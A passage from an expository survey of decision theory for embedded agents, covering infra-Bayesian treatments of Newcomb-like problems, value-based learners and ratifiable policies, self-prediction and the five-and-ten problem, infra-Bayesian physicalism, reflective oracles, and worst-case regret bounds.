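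This also explains why a slightly unreliable Omega is easier to deal with than a perfect one. Suppose that in the transparent problem Omega fills the second box 1 percent of the time even for an agent that would take both. Then an agent that would leave the \$1,000 has a small chance of seeing a full box after a wrong prediction and proving Omega wrong. The table gives the largest average loss per round for two policies, scaled so that receiving \$1,001,000 is a loss of 0 and receiving \$1,000,000 is a loss of about 0.001.

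| Number of rounds | Take only the second box if it is full, both if it is empty | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.989 |

In a single round, the two policies still tie. Over many rounds, the worst case for the better policy contains only about a hundred wrong predictions, because each one removes 1 percent of the remaining probability. The policy's average loss therefore falls towards its true loss of 0.001. If wrong predictions led to infinite reward instead of removing probability, one round would be enough to break the tie, since even a tiny chance of Nirvana makes the expected reward infinite.

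The table compares the construction with causal and evidential decision theory. For the transparent problem, it gives the choice made when the agent sees that the second box is full.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian construction | Best policy on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | Opaque box only | Opaque box only | Opaque box only |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
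| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, perfect Omega | Both boxes | Undefined | Indifferent | Second box only |
| Transparent boxes, 1 percent noise | Both boxes | Both boxes | Second box only, over many rounds | Second box only |

An agent that follows evidential decision theory pays the blackmailer because, once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there are no termites. The theory gives no recommendation when the boxes are transparent and Omega predicts perfectly. No agent can then see a full box and take both, so evaluating that choice would mean conditioning on an event of probability zero.

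The last column ranks policies by how well they do on average, as judged before a round begins. A causal decision theorist can object that an agent should choose the best act in the situation it is actually in, and after heads, paying Omega only loses \$100. This dispute is old, and *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) notes that decision theorists still disagree about the rational choice in Newcomb's problem. But Kosoy pointed out to Filan that agents who follow the classical theories would commit beforehand to paying if they could, so it seems reasonable to want a decision theory that makes such commitments unnecessary.

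### A Bayesian who chooses whole policies

A Bayesian can fill in the last column of the table without credal sets or vanishing probability. The Bayesian works out what Omega would predict for each policy, averages that policy's losses, and then picks the policy with the smallest average. This gives the best policy in every row, including the one where the infra-Bayesian construction is indifferent. *Updateless decision theory* is the view that one should choose a policy this way and keep to it whatever one observes.

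*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* contains a theorem that makes the objection sharper. Take any set $S$ of environments that may react to the agent's policy in a suitably continuous way. There is always an infra-Bayesian hypothesis $\Theta$ that ranks the same policies highest as maximin over $S$ does:

$$\arg\max_\pi\,\inf_{e\in S}E_{\pi\cdot e}(U)=\arg\max_\pi\,E_{\Theta(\pi)}(U).$$

Here $\pi\cdot e$ is the distribution over histories when policy $\pi$ interacts with environment $e$, and $U$ is the utility. If $S$ contains just one environment, the infimum has no effect, and the agent chooses exactly as updateless decision theory would. This version can also handle transparent boxes and a perfect Omega, because $\Theta$ specifies what happens to an agent with each policy. But then $\Theta$ contains the same information as the Bayesian's description of the problem.

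When the agent knows the rules, the infra-Bayesian construction has no advantage over a Bayesian who chooses whole policies. Some Bayesians do badly in these examples because they ignore how the environment reacts to their policy, which they could take into account without giving up precise probabilities. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls its own treatment of the examples "cheating, in a sense", since it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis.

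The construction is more useful to an agent that has to learn what kind of predictor it faces. Each environment in a supra-POMDP reacts only to what the agent actually does, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The supra-POMDP's dependence on the agent's policy comes from taking the worst case over the set of environments. The agent can therefore assign prior weights to "Omega predicts me correctly" and to other hypotheses, such as "someone fills the boxes at random", and update these weights with the rule that keeps its plans consistent.

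If a Bayesian agent considers environments that can react to its policy in any way, some of them will differ only in how they treat behaviour that the agent never shows. No amount of experience would let the agent tell these apart. Pseudocausality excludes problems where the agent's success depends on such differences.

There is also a general result about learning. The regret of a policy $\pi$ under a hypothesis $\Theta$ is the gap between the best value that any policy can guarantee and the value that $\pi$ guarantees:

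$$R(\pi,\Theta,U)=\max_{\pi^*}E_{\Theta(\pi^*)}(U)-E_{\Theta(\pi)}(U).$$

A collection of hypotheses is *learnable* if some way of choosing policies makes the regret under every hypothesis approach zero as the agent becomes more patient. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that an infra-Bayesian agent will learn any learnable collection if its prior gives each hypothesis some weight and it chooses the best policy under that prior. If such a collection includes the Newcomb hypothesis, the agent must learn to take only the opaque box in almost every round, because otherwise its regret would not approach zero.

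Bayesians have an equivalent theorem for ordinary environments. The infra-Bayesian version extends it to predictors and lets the agent leave the rest of a predictor's behaviour unspecified. In the betting game, Ingrid doesn't need a prior over all the ways Omega might choose questions, as a Bayesian would. But the theorem doesn't establish that a broad and practical collection of hypotheses about predictors is learnable, and that would matter most for an agent that starts out knowing little.

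The construction is also very large, because each state contains a whole policy and the number of policies grows extremely fast. Suppose a round has five decisions, with two possible actions at each decision and two possible observations between consecutive decisions. There are then 31 situations in which the agent might have to act, and so $2^{31}$ policies, about two billion. A Bayesian who compares every policy has the same difficulty. A practical agent of either kind would need a shorter description of what the predictor reacts to, such as a single predicted choice.

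### Learners that value single actions

Many reinforcement learning programs estimate the value of each action from the rewards that followed it and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. They never compare whole policies. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) investigates what these value-based learners do when rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its action.

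In one example, a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both. The careful days have fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so the data favour careful driving. But once many such cars are on the road and always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety gain disappears. The experiment missed this effect because it measured the value of individual careful actions, rather than the value of a careful policy that other drivers could learn to predict.

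Their version of Newcomb's problem makes the difference exact. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability $p$, that action pays $10p$ on average, while taking both pays $10p+5$. So taking both always looks better by 5. But the average reward of the whole policy is

$$p\cdot10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p,$$

which is highest when the agent never takes both. An agent that always takes only the opaque box earns 10 a round, and an agent that always takes both earns 5.

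Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can't settle on the better policy. They call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent has this policy. If a learner's policy converges, its value estimates become accurate for all actions, and it eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate, then its final policy must be ratifiable. If some other action were better under that policy, the learner would find out and change its policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

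The usual way of measuring a learner's success doesn't reveal this failure. In research on *bandit* problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options, regret typically compares the learner's reward with what another option would have paid in the same rounds. Against any fixed prediction, taking both boxes pays more, so a learner that takes both has no regret of this kind even though it earns less. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* describes a version of Newcomb's problem where an agent that chooses one option with probability $p$ earns

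$$\tfrac14+\tfrac p2+\tfrac{(1-p)p}{4}.$$

This rises from 1/4 at $p=0$ to 3/4 at $p=1$, and the paper argues that requiring an agent to minimise regret there would be undesirable. The infra-Bayesian definition avoids the problem because it compares whole policies, each with the predictions that go with it.

Ratifiable policies are sometimes the best ones. In *Death in Damascus*, Death goes to whichever city it predicts the agent will choose, and the agent survives only by being in the other one. If Death knows the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of the agent's coin toss, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability 1/2. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, the best policy is to play each move with probability 1/3. Some value-based learners find this policy, and a maximin agent that assumes nothing about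 the opponent's moves also chooses it.

When a game has several ratifiable policies, a learner may end up with a poor one. Suppose two players with the same policy each get a reward of 2 if they both choose $a$, 1 if they both choose $b$, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing $b$ is ratifiable, because an agent that switched to $a$ while the other kept choosing $b$ would get nothing. A learner can therefore get stuck choosing $b$ and receive 1 instead of 2.

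Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used to prove that reflective oracles exist, to show that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment reacts continuously to the agent's policy. But a learner may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, a learner that always favours one action, apart from occasional random exploration, never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so its policy never converges. Learners do better if their probability of choosing an action rises smoothly with its estimated value. In a version where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, these learners reliably find that policy if they reduce their randomness slowly enough.

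Even these smoother learners can fail. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action equally often, but any learner that comes close to this policy gets pushed away again. They prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges. They also ran experiments on rock-paper-scissors in which a win was worth 1, a loss was worth −10, and the opponent played each move as often as the learner did. A learner that usually picked its highest-valued move kept changing which move it favoured, and each cycle took longer than the last. This resembles the example of the Bayesian watching coin tosses in doubling runs, except that the learner's own behaviour produces the pattern it fails to learn.

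Another solution is to estimate the value of whole policies. In repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem, a learner could take only the opaque box for a hundred rounds, take both for the next hundred, and compare its earnings. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners of this kind converge to the best of the policies they consider. They also mention methods that learn to predict a policy's expected reward from its description. In principle these methods avoid the failures above, but it is unclear how practical they would be. Learners that evaluate whole policies don't need credal sets or an explicit model of the predictor, but they have to try out policies to learn how the predictor reacts. The infra-Bayesian program that Aryal and colleagues built also chooses the best policy in Newcomb's problem, but it didn't have to learn anything, because they gave it the predictor's accuracy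 and all the payoffs in advance.

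## How can an agent reason about its own actions as part of the world?

In the examples with Omega, someone had already worked out what each policy would lead to. An embedded agent has to work this out from its own model of the world, and its action is one of the facts in that model. Jeffrey's theory treats the action like any other fact and gives it a probability. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that an agent should assign no probability to its own action while it is deciding.

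### Probabilities for one's own acts

Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent's probabilities for its own actions are useless. In the earlier swim example, halving the probabilities of a swim with and without cramp lowers the agent's probability of swimming from 0.4 to 0.2. The desirability of swimming stays at 8 because the only probability that affects it is the chance of cramp *given* a swim, which doesn't change.

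Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds an argument about bets. Suppose an agent can choose $a$, which is worth \$10, or $b$, which is worth \$7, and someone offers it a ticket that pays a dollar if it chooses $a$. The agent should buy the ticket at any price below a dollar and then choose $a$. If betting rates measure beliefs, the agent is certain that it will choose $a$, so it no longer regards $b$ as possible and has nothing left to decide. Levi concludes that a theory of choice could never rule out an available option, because the agent would already have ruled out every option the theory rejects.

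Bets on one's own acts are also odd because an agent's willingness to make them depends on the net gain and not on the odds, according to the argument summarised in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002). In the example, the agent would pay \$1 for a ticket that pays \$5 if it chooses $b$, because $b$ is then worth \$11. It would refuse to pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays 50 cents, although the odds are the same.

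Levi's agent is certain that it will take exactly one of its options and regards each as a serious possibility, but the set of probability distributions it may hold over them is empty. This is an early example of a partial description that leaves out the agent's own choice. It goes further than the credal set for blue in Ellsberg's urn, which does contain distributions. The agent lacks these probabilities only while it is deliberating, so it can still have probabilities for acts that it isn't currently choosing. For the same reason, Levi denies that choosing a whole plan in advance is equivalent to making each choice when it comes up, so his view conflicts with theories in which agents choose whole policies.

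Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, replies that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. This seems right about the bets, because a bet that changes which option is best is a bad measure of what the agent believed before it was offered. The agent may still have had a belief to measure. Joyce also argues that agents need beliefs about their own acts. These beliefs don't justify an act, but they help to explain how a decision produces it.

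Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, warns that gaps in an agent's probabilities would spread. The usual definition of conditional probability is

$$P(E\mid A)=\frac{P(E\wedge A)}{P(A)},$$

which has no value if $P(A)$ has none. Yet Levi evaluates an option $A$ by the probabilities of its consequences given $A$. He can avoid the problem by treating conditional probabilities as basic, as some philosophers do anyway. The gap is then harmless, but the agent needs some other source for the conditional probabilities.

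Liu and Price defend a more modest form of the thesis. They connect it to transparency, the idea that we answer questions about our own present attitudes by looking at what the attitudes are about. Someone asked "do you believe it will rain?" thinks about the weather. Similarly, someone asked "what will you do?" in the middle of a decision answers by deciding. On this view, an observer with the same evidence could still assign a probability to the act.

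### The five-and-ten problem

Spohn and Levi thought that self-prediction was pointless or left nothing to decide. Self-prediction can also make an agent choose badly. Suppose the agent that is offered a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill reasons by proof. It knows its own program and the rules of the problem, and it searches all proofs up to some great length. If it finds a proof that "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$", with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

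Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". In ordinary logic, "if $A$ then $B$" is false only if $A$ is true and $B$ is false, so any conditional about an act that the agent doesn't perform is true. This leads to a proof of $P$ by the reasoning behind a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

1. Suppose the agent can find a proof of $P$. It then takes the five and gets 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well. This establishes "if $P$ is provable, then $P$".
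2. Construct a sentence $Q$ that is equivalent to "if $Q$ is provable, then $P$". Such sentences exist for the same reason that the Liar does.
3. Suppose $Q$ is provable. Then "$Q$ is provable" is provable too, and together with $Q$ it yields a proof of $P$. By step 1, $P$ is true.
4. Step 3 has shown that if $Q$ is provable, then $P$. This is just what $Q$ says, so we have proved $Q$.
5. Since we have proved $Q$, it is provable, and $P$ follows.

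The argument is finite, so an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the five. Every step is valid, and $P$ is true because the agent never takes the ten. But the agent wants to know what it would have got if it had taken the ten, and $P$ gives the wrong answer to that question.

One remedy is to make the agent take any action it proves it won't take. Before comparing the bills, it searches for a proof that it won't take the ten, and takes the ten if it finds one. Suppose $P$ were still provable. It also follows from the rules of the problem that if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10. The agent can't get both 0 and 10, so there would be a proof that it doesn't take the ten. If the first search is long enough to find that proof, the agent would take the ten and get 10, which makes $P$ false. Step 1 therefore fails. If the agent's axioms prove only truths, no proof of $P$ is short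 enough for the agent to find, and it takes the ten.

The rule keeps both acts open from the agent's point of view, much as Levi required. That is enough here because the problem's rules specify what each bill is worth. In harder problems, an agent may find no proof about an act's consequences, for example if they depend on another program that resembles the agent's own.

Probabilities can give answers where proofs cannot, but they have a similar weakness. Suppose a robot gives probability 0.001 to taking the ten rather than the five. It believes it would take the ten only because of a fault in its circuits, which nine times out of ten would also make it drop the money. Given that it takes the ten, it expects to get \$1, so it takes the five. These probabilities may all be accurate, but they describe the rare occasions when such a robot takes the ten, and the robot needs to know what would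 happen if it took the ten with its circuits working. So besides treating its own action as undecided, an agent needs a rule for which other facts to hold fixed when it imagines acting differently.

### Removing possibilities instead of conditioning

Kosoy and Appel's rule starts from a hypothesis that leaves the output of the agent's own program open. To find out what would happen if the program chose the ten, the agent discards every possibility in which the program chooses something else. It then takes the worst case among the remaining possibilities, without scaling up their weights.

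Let the loss be the fraction of \$20 that the agent fails to get, so the ten has a loss of 0.5 and the five a loss of 0.75. If the agent assigns no probabilities to its own act, its hypothesis includes a distribution in which it certainly takes the ten and another in which it certainly takes the five. The ten then scores 0.5 and the five 0.75, and the agent takes the ten because its score is lower. Suppose instead that its hypothesis is a single distribution with probability 0.9 for the ten. For each act, removing the possibility that the agent takes the other leaves a score of $0.9\times0.5=0.45$ for the ten and $0.1\times0.75=0.075$ for the five, so it takes the five.

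Levi's advice is therefore essential for this kind of agent. In the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy writes that an agent must have Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour for such comparisons to mean anything. A Bayesian can fairly answer that the second calculation fails only because nobody rescaled the probabilities. Conditioning rescales them and gives 0.5 and 0.75 here, but it is undefined if the agent gives an act probability zero, and it is misleading in cases like the faulty circuits.

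### Finding oneself in a physical world

Most of the agents so far, including the infra-Bayesian ones, assume a fixed boundary between themselves and the world. Observations come in, actions go out, and the hypotheses describe what happens outside. The laws of physics are stated in terms of particles and fields, so such an agent has to add *bridge rules* that translate these into its own observations. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, try to do without the boundary.

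Bridge rules make the agent's hypotheses long and distort its judgment of which hypotheses are simple. If someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, the robot might consider the hypothesis "physics changes when every pixel goes black." An agent that describes the world through its pixels can state this by adding only a few words to the usual theory, even though it is absurd as physics because it gives one camera a special role in the laws of nature. Such an agent also can't treat evolution as an explanation of its own existence, because it takes that existence for granted.

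A natural reply is that a Bayesian will learn its bridge rules anyway. If the rules take a kilobyte to write down, Solomonoff induction makes at most about a kilobyte's worth of prediction errors while learning them. Kosoy and Appel accept that this is a modest number of errors for an ideal predictor, but point out that an agent which has to act may learn much more slowly. An agent that must guess an $n$-digit binary password to get any reward may need about $2^n$ attempts, even though the password is only $n$ bits long.

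Their own hypotheses jointly describe the physical state $x$ of the universe over its whole history and a "computational universe" $y$, which assigns an output to every program the agent might care about. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of joint distributions over $y$ and $x$, each of which may sum to less than one. It can leave open what a program outputs and still specify how the physical world would depend on that output.

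The *bridge transform* uses these differences to determine which programs the universe runs. It adds a third item, $\alpha$, which is the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. Let $\omega$ be a way of distributing probability over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ in which $y$ always belongs to $\alpha$. The transform accepts $\omega$ if, for every function $s$ that replaces computational universes with others, the distribution

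$$\omega_s(y',x)=\sum_{\alpha\ni y'}\;\sum_{y:\,s(y)=y'}\omega(y,\alpha,x)$$

belongs to $\Theta$. In other words, if physics really leaves several outputs open, we must be able to swap one for another without contradicting the hypothesis.

Take a single program that outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp that is the whole physical world.

| Hypothesis | Proposed description | After swapping the output | Accepted? |
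|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on exactly if the output is 1 | Output 1, lamp on, physics leaves the output open | Output 0, lamp on | No |
| The lamp is on exactly if the output is 1 | Output 1, lamp on, physics settles the output | Nothing to swap | Yes |
| The lamp is always on | Output 1, lamp on, physics leaves the output open | Output 0, lamp on | Yes |
| The lamp is always on | Output 1, lamp on, physics settles the output | Nothing to swap | Yes |

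Under the first hypothesis, the universe must be running the program, since anyone could read the program's output off the lamp. Under the second, it may or may not be. The transform never rules out that a program is running, and because the agent plans for the worst case, this restricts the preferences it can have.

In an intermediate case, the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program's output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by $0.3+0.1=0.4$. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability that the program is not running equals this overlap, so the universe runs it with probability at least 0.6.

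The agent locates itself by applying the same test to its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations as input and produces an action. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives Filan an example in which the input is a red room and the action is to raise the left or the right hand. If a hypothesis implies that the physical world would differ depending on which hand the program chooses, then under that hypothesis the universe runs the program on that input, and the agent will see a red room. Nobody has to specify which physical object is the agent, and the number of copies that see the room makes no difference. Kosoy doubts that copies can be counted at all, since a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors could count as one copy or two.

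In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's program receives the input "there is a five and a ten on the table". The robot ends up holding a bill that depends on the program's output, so the universe runs the program on this input. The agent compares "the program outputs five" with "the program outputs ten", and takes the ten. The Löbian proof doesn't arise, because the hypothesis doesn't specify the output and the agent doesn't look for proofs about it. This solves the problem for an agent built this way, but it doesn't explain how an agent that reasons by proof should treat what it can prove about itself.

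The bridge transform also requires this openness. A Bayesian that is certain of a program's output can't substitute a different output, so the transform would imply that the universe runs the program even if nothing physical depends on it. As Kosoy puts it, the answer to "is the universe running 2+2?" would always be yes.

The agent also needs to know which of its program's outputs to count as its own choices. Someone might simulate it with false memories, and Kosoy and Appel argue that if it took responsibility for what it does in such a simulation, it could never trust its memory enough to learn. They therefore count only histories in which the universe also ran the program at every earlier step and the remembered actions are the ones it would really have taken. They call this definition tentative and support it with only one result.

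An agent's values have to change along with its beliefs, because different hypotheses may describe the world in different terms. A loss function about paperclips, for example, may have no meaning in a theory of quantum fields. Kosoy and Appel therefore define losses over which programs run and what they output. An agent with these losses values a simulation of a thing as much as the thing itself, so it can't prefer a classical world that contains a simulated quantum one to a quantum world that contains a simulated classical one.

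Kosoy and Appel's theorems concern the bridge transform on finite sets and assume that the agent has access to its own source code. They don't show that the agent learns or does well. Kosoy told Filan that they hadn't proved any bounds on the agent's losses, though she expected simple bounds to hold when a harmless experiment can reveal which universe the agent is in. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 follow-up that revises the transform, still lists the lack of such bounds as the biggest gap in the theory.

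### Agents on each other's lists

Kosoy argues that an embedded agent can never have a true and complete hypothesis about its world. If so, it would have to use partial descriptions. But some precise Bayesian agents can have such a hypothesis, at least in principle.

Suppose two agents play a game repeatedly, and each has a list of policies that the other might follow. Each agent works out its best response to its own list, but that response may not be on the other's list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why we can't fix this by adding the missing response. If we add agent 1's policy to agent 2's list, agent 2's beliefs change, and its best response may change too. We then have to add the new response to agent 1's list, which may change agent 1's policy, and so on. The lists need to contain the best responses to themselves from the start.

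In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used reflective oracles to find such lists. Each agent's hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can generate. A program with the same access can compute both the weighted mixture of these hypotheses and a best response to it. The other agent is therefore also such a program, so an environment that contains it is on the list.

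The oracle's randomness resolves the conflicts between the agents. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies, where Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ. Ann plays heads if the oracle says that Bob is more likely to play heads, and Bob plays heads if it says that Ann is more likely to play tails. If Bob favoured heads, Ann would always play heads, so Bob would always play tails. If he favoured tails, Ann would always play tails, so Bob would always play heads. The only consistent answers make both play heads with probability 1/2, which is also the equilibrium of the game.

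*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth et al., 2025) proves that such an oracle exists for programs with any finite number of possible outputs, and that a program can approach the oracle's answers in the limit. The program builds the oracle in stages. At stage $k$, each answer is a multiple of $2^{-k}$, and all later stages together can change it by at most $2^{-k}$.

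If a Bayesian agent's hypotheses include the true one, its predictions about the entire future converge to the true probabilities, as David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used this theorem in 1993 to show that players who best respond to such beliefs in a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Players who don't know the rules of the game may not come close to one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that they do if they explore by picking a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and following the best policy under that hypothesis for a while.

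These results refute the claim that no precise agent can have a true hypothesis about a world that contains agents like itself. But they rely on giving the agents and their world the same oracle, which no computer can run exactly. They don't help an agent that has less computing power than its world.

### Agents that predict themselves

The hypotheses of these oracle agents describe other agents but not the agent itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis is a "universe" that gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as its observations, though the agent still uses a single probability distribution over everything. The agent updates on both actions and observations, so it can learn about the world from what it does. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward conditional on taking it. This is evidential decision theory, and it requires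 the probabilities that Levi wanted to forbid.

Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Our agent gives probability $w$ to a universe in which the other player is a copy that always acts as it does, and $1-w$ to one in which the other player's choice is independent. In both universes, each player cooperates with probability 1/2. The expected rewards are

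$$E(\text{cooperate})=1.5+1.5w,\qquad E(\text{defect})=3-2w,$$

so the agent cooperates if $w$ is above 3/7. An agent that keeps its own act out of its hypotheses sees only a player who cooperates half the time. It expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects.

An infra-Bayesian physicalist would also cooperate with an exact copy, but for a different reason. Both players run the same program on the same input, so supposing a different output means supposing a different action for both. If the other player is only similar, the physicalist's hypothesis would have to specify how the two programs' outputs are related, whereas the self-predicting agent can learn that relation from experience as an ordinary correlation.

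*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that a simplicity prior already favours such correlations. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe and "another one of the same" takes 20, a universe with two copies of the agent starts with $2^{980}$ times the weight of a universe with that agent and a particular unrelated agent of equal length. The paper proves that under a Solomonoff-style prior, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other, but this may be too little to make cooperation worthwhile. Evidential reasoning also has its usual drawbacks, such as paying in XOR blackmail.

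The paper introduces a *reflective universal inductor* so that the agent's hypotheses can include the true universe. This predictor can consistently predict universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. The paper proves that such a predictor exists and offers it as an alternative to reflective oracles. No computer could run it exactly, since its hypotheses include every computable universe.

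The main result about behaviour is that such agents converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium* if their lists include the true hypothesis. In this state, each agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about itself. The equilibrium is subjective because the convergence theorem covers only what happens under the policy the agent actually follows, so its beliefs about actions it has stopped taking can remain wrong. The paper needs further conditions to show that agents approach an equilibrium based on the true similarities between them.

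Suppose an agent chooses every day between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It gives probability 0.99 to the ten being counterfeit and worthless, and it values each day's money 2 percent less than the previous day's. Testing the ten once would cost it \$4.90 on average, while the chance of discovering a genuine ten is worth only about \$2.45 in later gains, so it takes the five every day. Both of its hypotheses make the same predictions about taking the five, and these all come true. If the ten is genuine, the agent never finds out, even though the true universe was among its hypotheses from the start.

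## What does planning for the worst case gain and cost?

The agent that takes the five-dollar bill every day never learns that the ten is genuine, even though its hypotheses include the true universe. So besides a true hypothesis, we want a guarantee about how much the agent will earn. If the hypothesis leaves facts open, we can't guarantee the best result for the actual environment, because that result depends on facts the agent doesn't model. It is still possible to guarantee that, over many rounds, the agent will earn about as much as it could have secured by knowing the true hypothesis from the start and assuming the worst about everything else.

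### Regret against the worst case

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) makes this promise exact for an agent that faces the same decision problem $T$ times. In each round, the agent picks an action $a$, observes an outcome $o$, and gets a reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis $M$ gives a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes for every action. The environment may use a different distribution from that set each round, and its choice may depend on everything the agent has done so far. The hypothesis is true if the environment always uses a distribution in the set for the agent's chosen action.

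Regret (REG) is again the gap between the reward the best policy could guarantee under a hypothesis and the reward the agent's policy guarantees. If $f^M(a)$ is the lower expectation of the reward for action $a$, the best policy can guarantee $T\max_a f^M(a)$ over the $T$ rounds.

Kosoy's earlier *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) identifies $\max_a f^M(a)$ with the value of a zero-sum game whose payoffs the agent has to learn. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. An agent that chooses each move with equal probability is guaranteed an expected score of 1/2 per round, and no policy can guarantee more. If the opponent plays rock every time, this agent still averages 1/2 and has no regret by the definition above, although paper would have won every round.

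The agent has to do better if its list also contains the hypothesis "the opponent always plays rock". That hypothesis is true as well, and it guarantees a reward of 1 to an agent that plays paper. If the agent has low regret under every hypothesis on its list, its average reward must approach the highest value that any true hypothesis guarantees. So it can exploit a weak opponent, as long as one of its hypotheses describes the weakness.

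Appel and Kosoy avoid the more common practice of measuring regret against the best policy in hindsight because, in some problems with several steps per round, that regret must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### The price of finding out

An agent with low regret has to try actions that might turn out badly. To measure this cost, Appel and Kosoy adapt the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had developed for ordinary hypotheses. Let $\bar M$ be the agent's current forecast for each action. The agent chooses a distribution $p$ over actions, and an imaginary opponent then looks for hypotheses that promise much more than the agent expects to earn, but that $p$ would hardly help it to tell apart from its forecast:

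$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\bar M)=\min_p\max_\mu\Bigl\{E\bigl[\max_{a'} f^M(a')-f^{\bar M}(a)\bigr]\;:\;E\bigl[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\bigr]\le\varepsilon^2\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the agent's list of hypotheses, and $\mu$ gives them weights that sum to at most 1. The expectations weight each hypothesis by $\mu$ and each action by $p$. $D$ is the distance from the forecast to the credal set, and it is zero if the forecast lies inside the set.

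Suppose there are a hundred boxes. Under each hypothesis, one particular box always contains a prize worth 1, and the others may contain anything. If the agent expects every box to be empty, only opening the right box can prove it wrong. It can do no better than open boxes at random, and the coefficient is $100\varepsilon^2$ for small $\varepsilon$. With a thousand boxes it would be $1000\varepsilon^2$, so the loss incurred while learning grows with the number of boxes.

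Appel and Kosoy's main theorem turns the coefficient into a bound on regret. Suppose a forecaster satisfies two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$, whichever hypothesis is true. Its total squared distance from the true hypothesis over $T$ rounds is at most $\beta$, and it overestimates the total reward by at most $\alpha$. With $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$, there is a policy whose regret under every hypothesis on the list satisfies

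$$\mathrm{REG}\le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta,$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$ is the coefficient for the least favourable forecast.

If the lists of hypotheses and outcomes are finite, a prediction market provides such a forecaster. As in Kosoy's earlier market for incomplete models, each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the forecasts leave its credal set. This alone doesn't prevent overestimates. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees that an action pays at least 0.7 on average, the action really pays 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, but the agent is disappointed every round. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who always bets that the reward will be lower than the forecast. With suitable starting budgets for the bettors, they prove that

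$$\beta\le\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta},\qquad \alpha\le\sqrt T\Bigl(2\sqrt{\ln2}+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Bigr).$$

For a thousand hypotheses, a million rounds and $\delta=0.001$, $\beta$ is at most about 14.5 and $\alpha$ is at most about 5,400. If the largest reward is a dollar, this bound on $\alpha$ is roughly half a cent per round.

These results nearly determine which problems an agent can learn, where learning means that its regret grows no faster than $T^q$ for some $q<1$. An agent can learn a problem if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$ and a good enough forecaster exists. No policy can learn it if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power. The exact growth rate of regret is less certain. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the upper bound grows like $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound like $T^{1/2}$, ignoring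 any regret due to forecasting.

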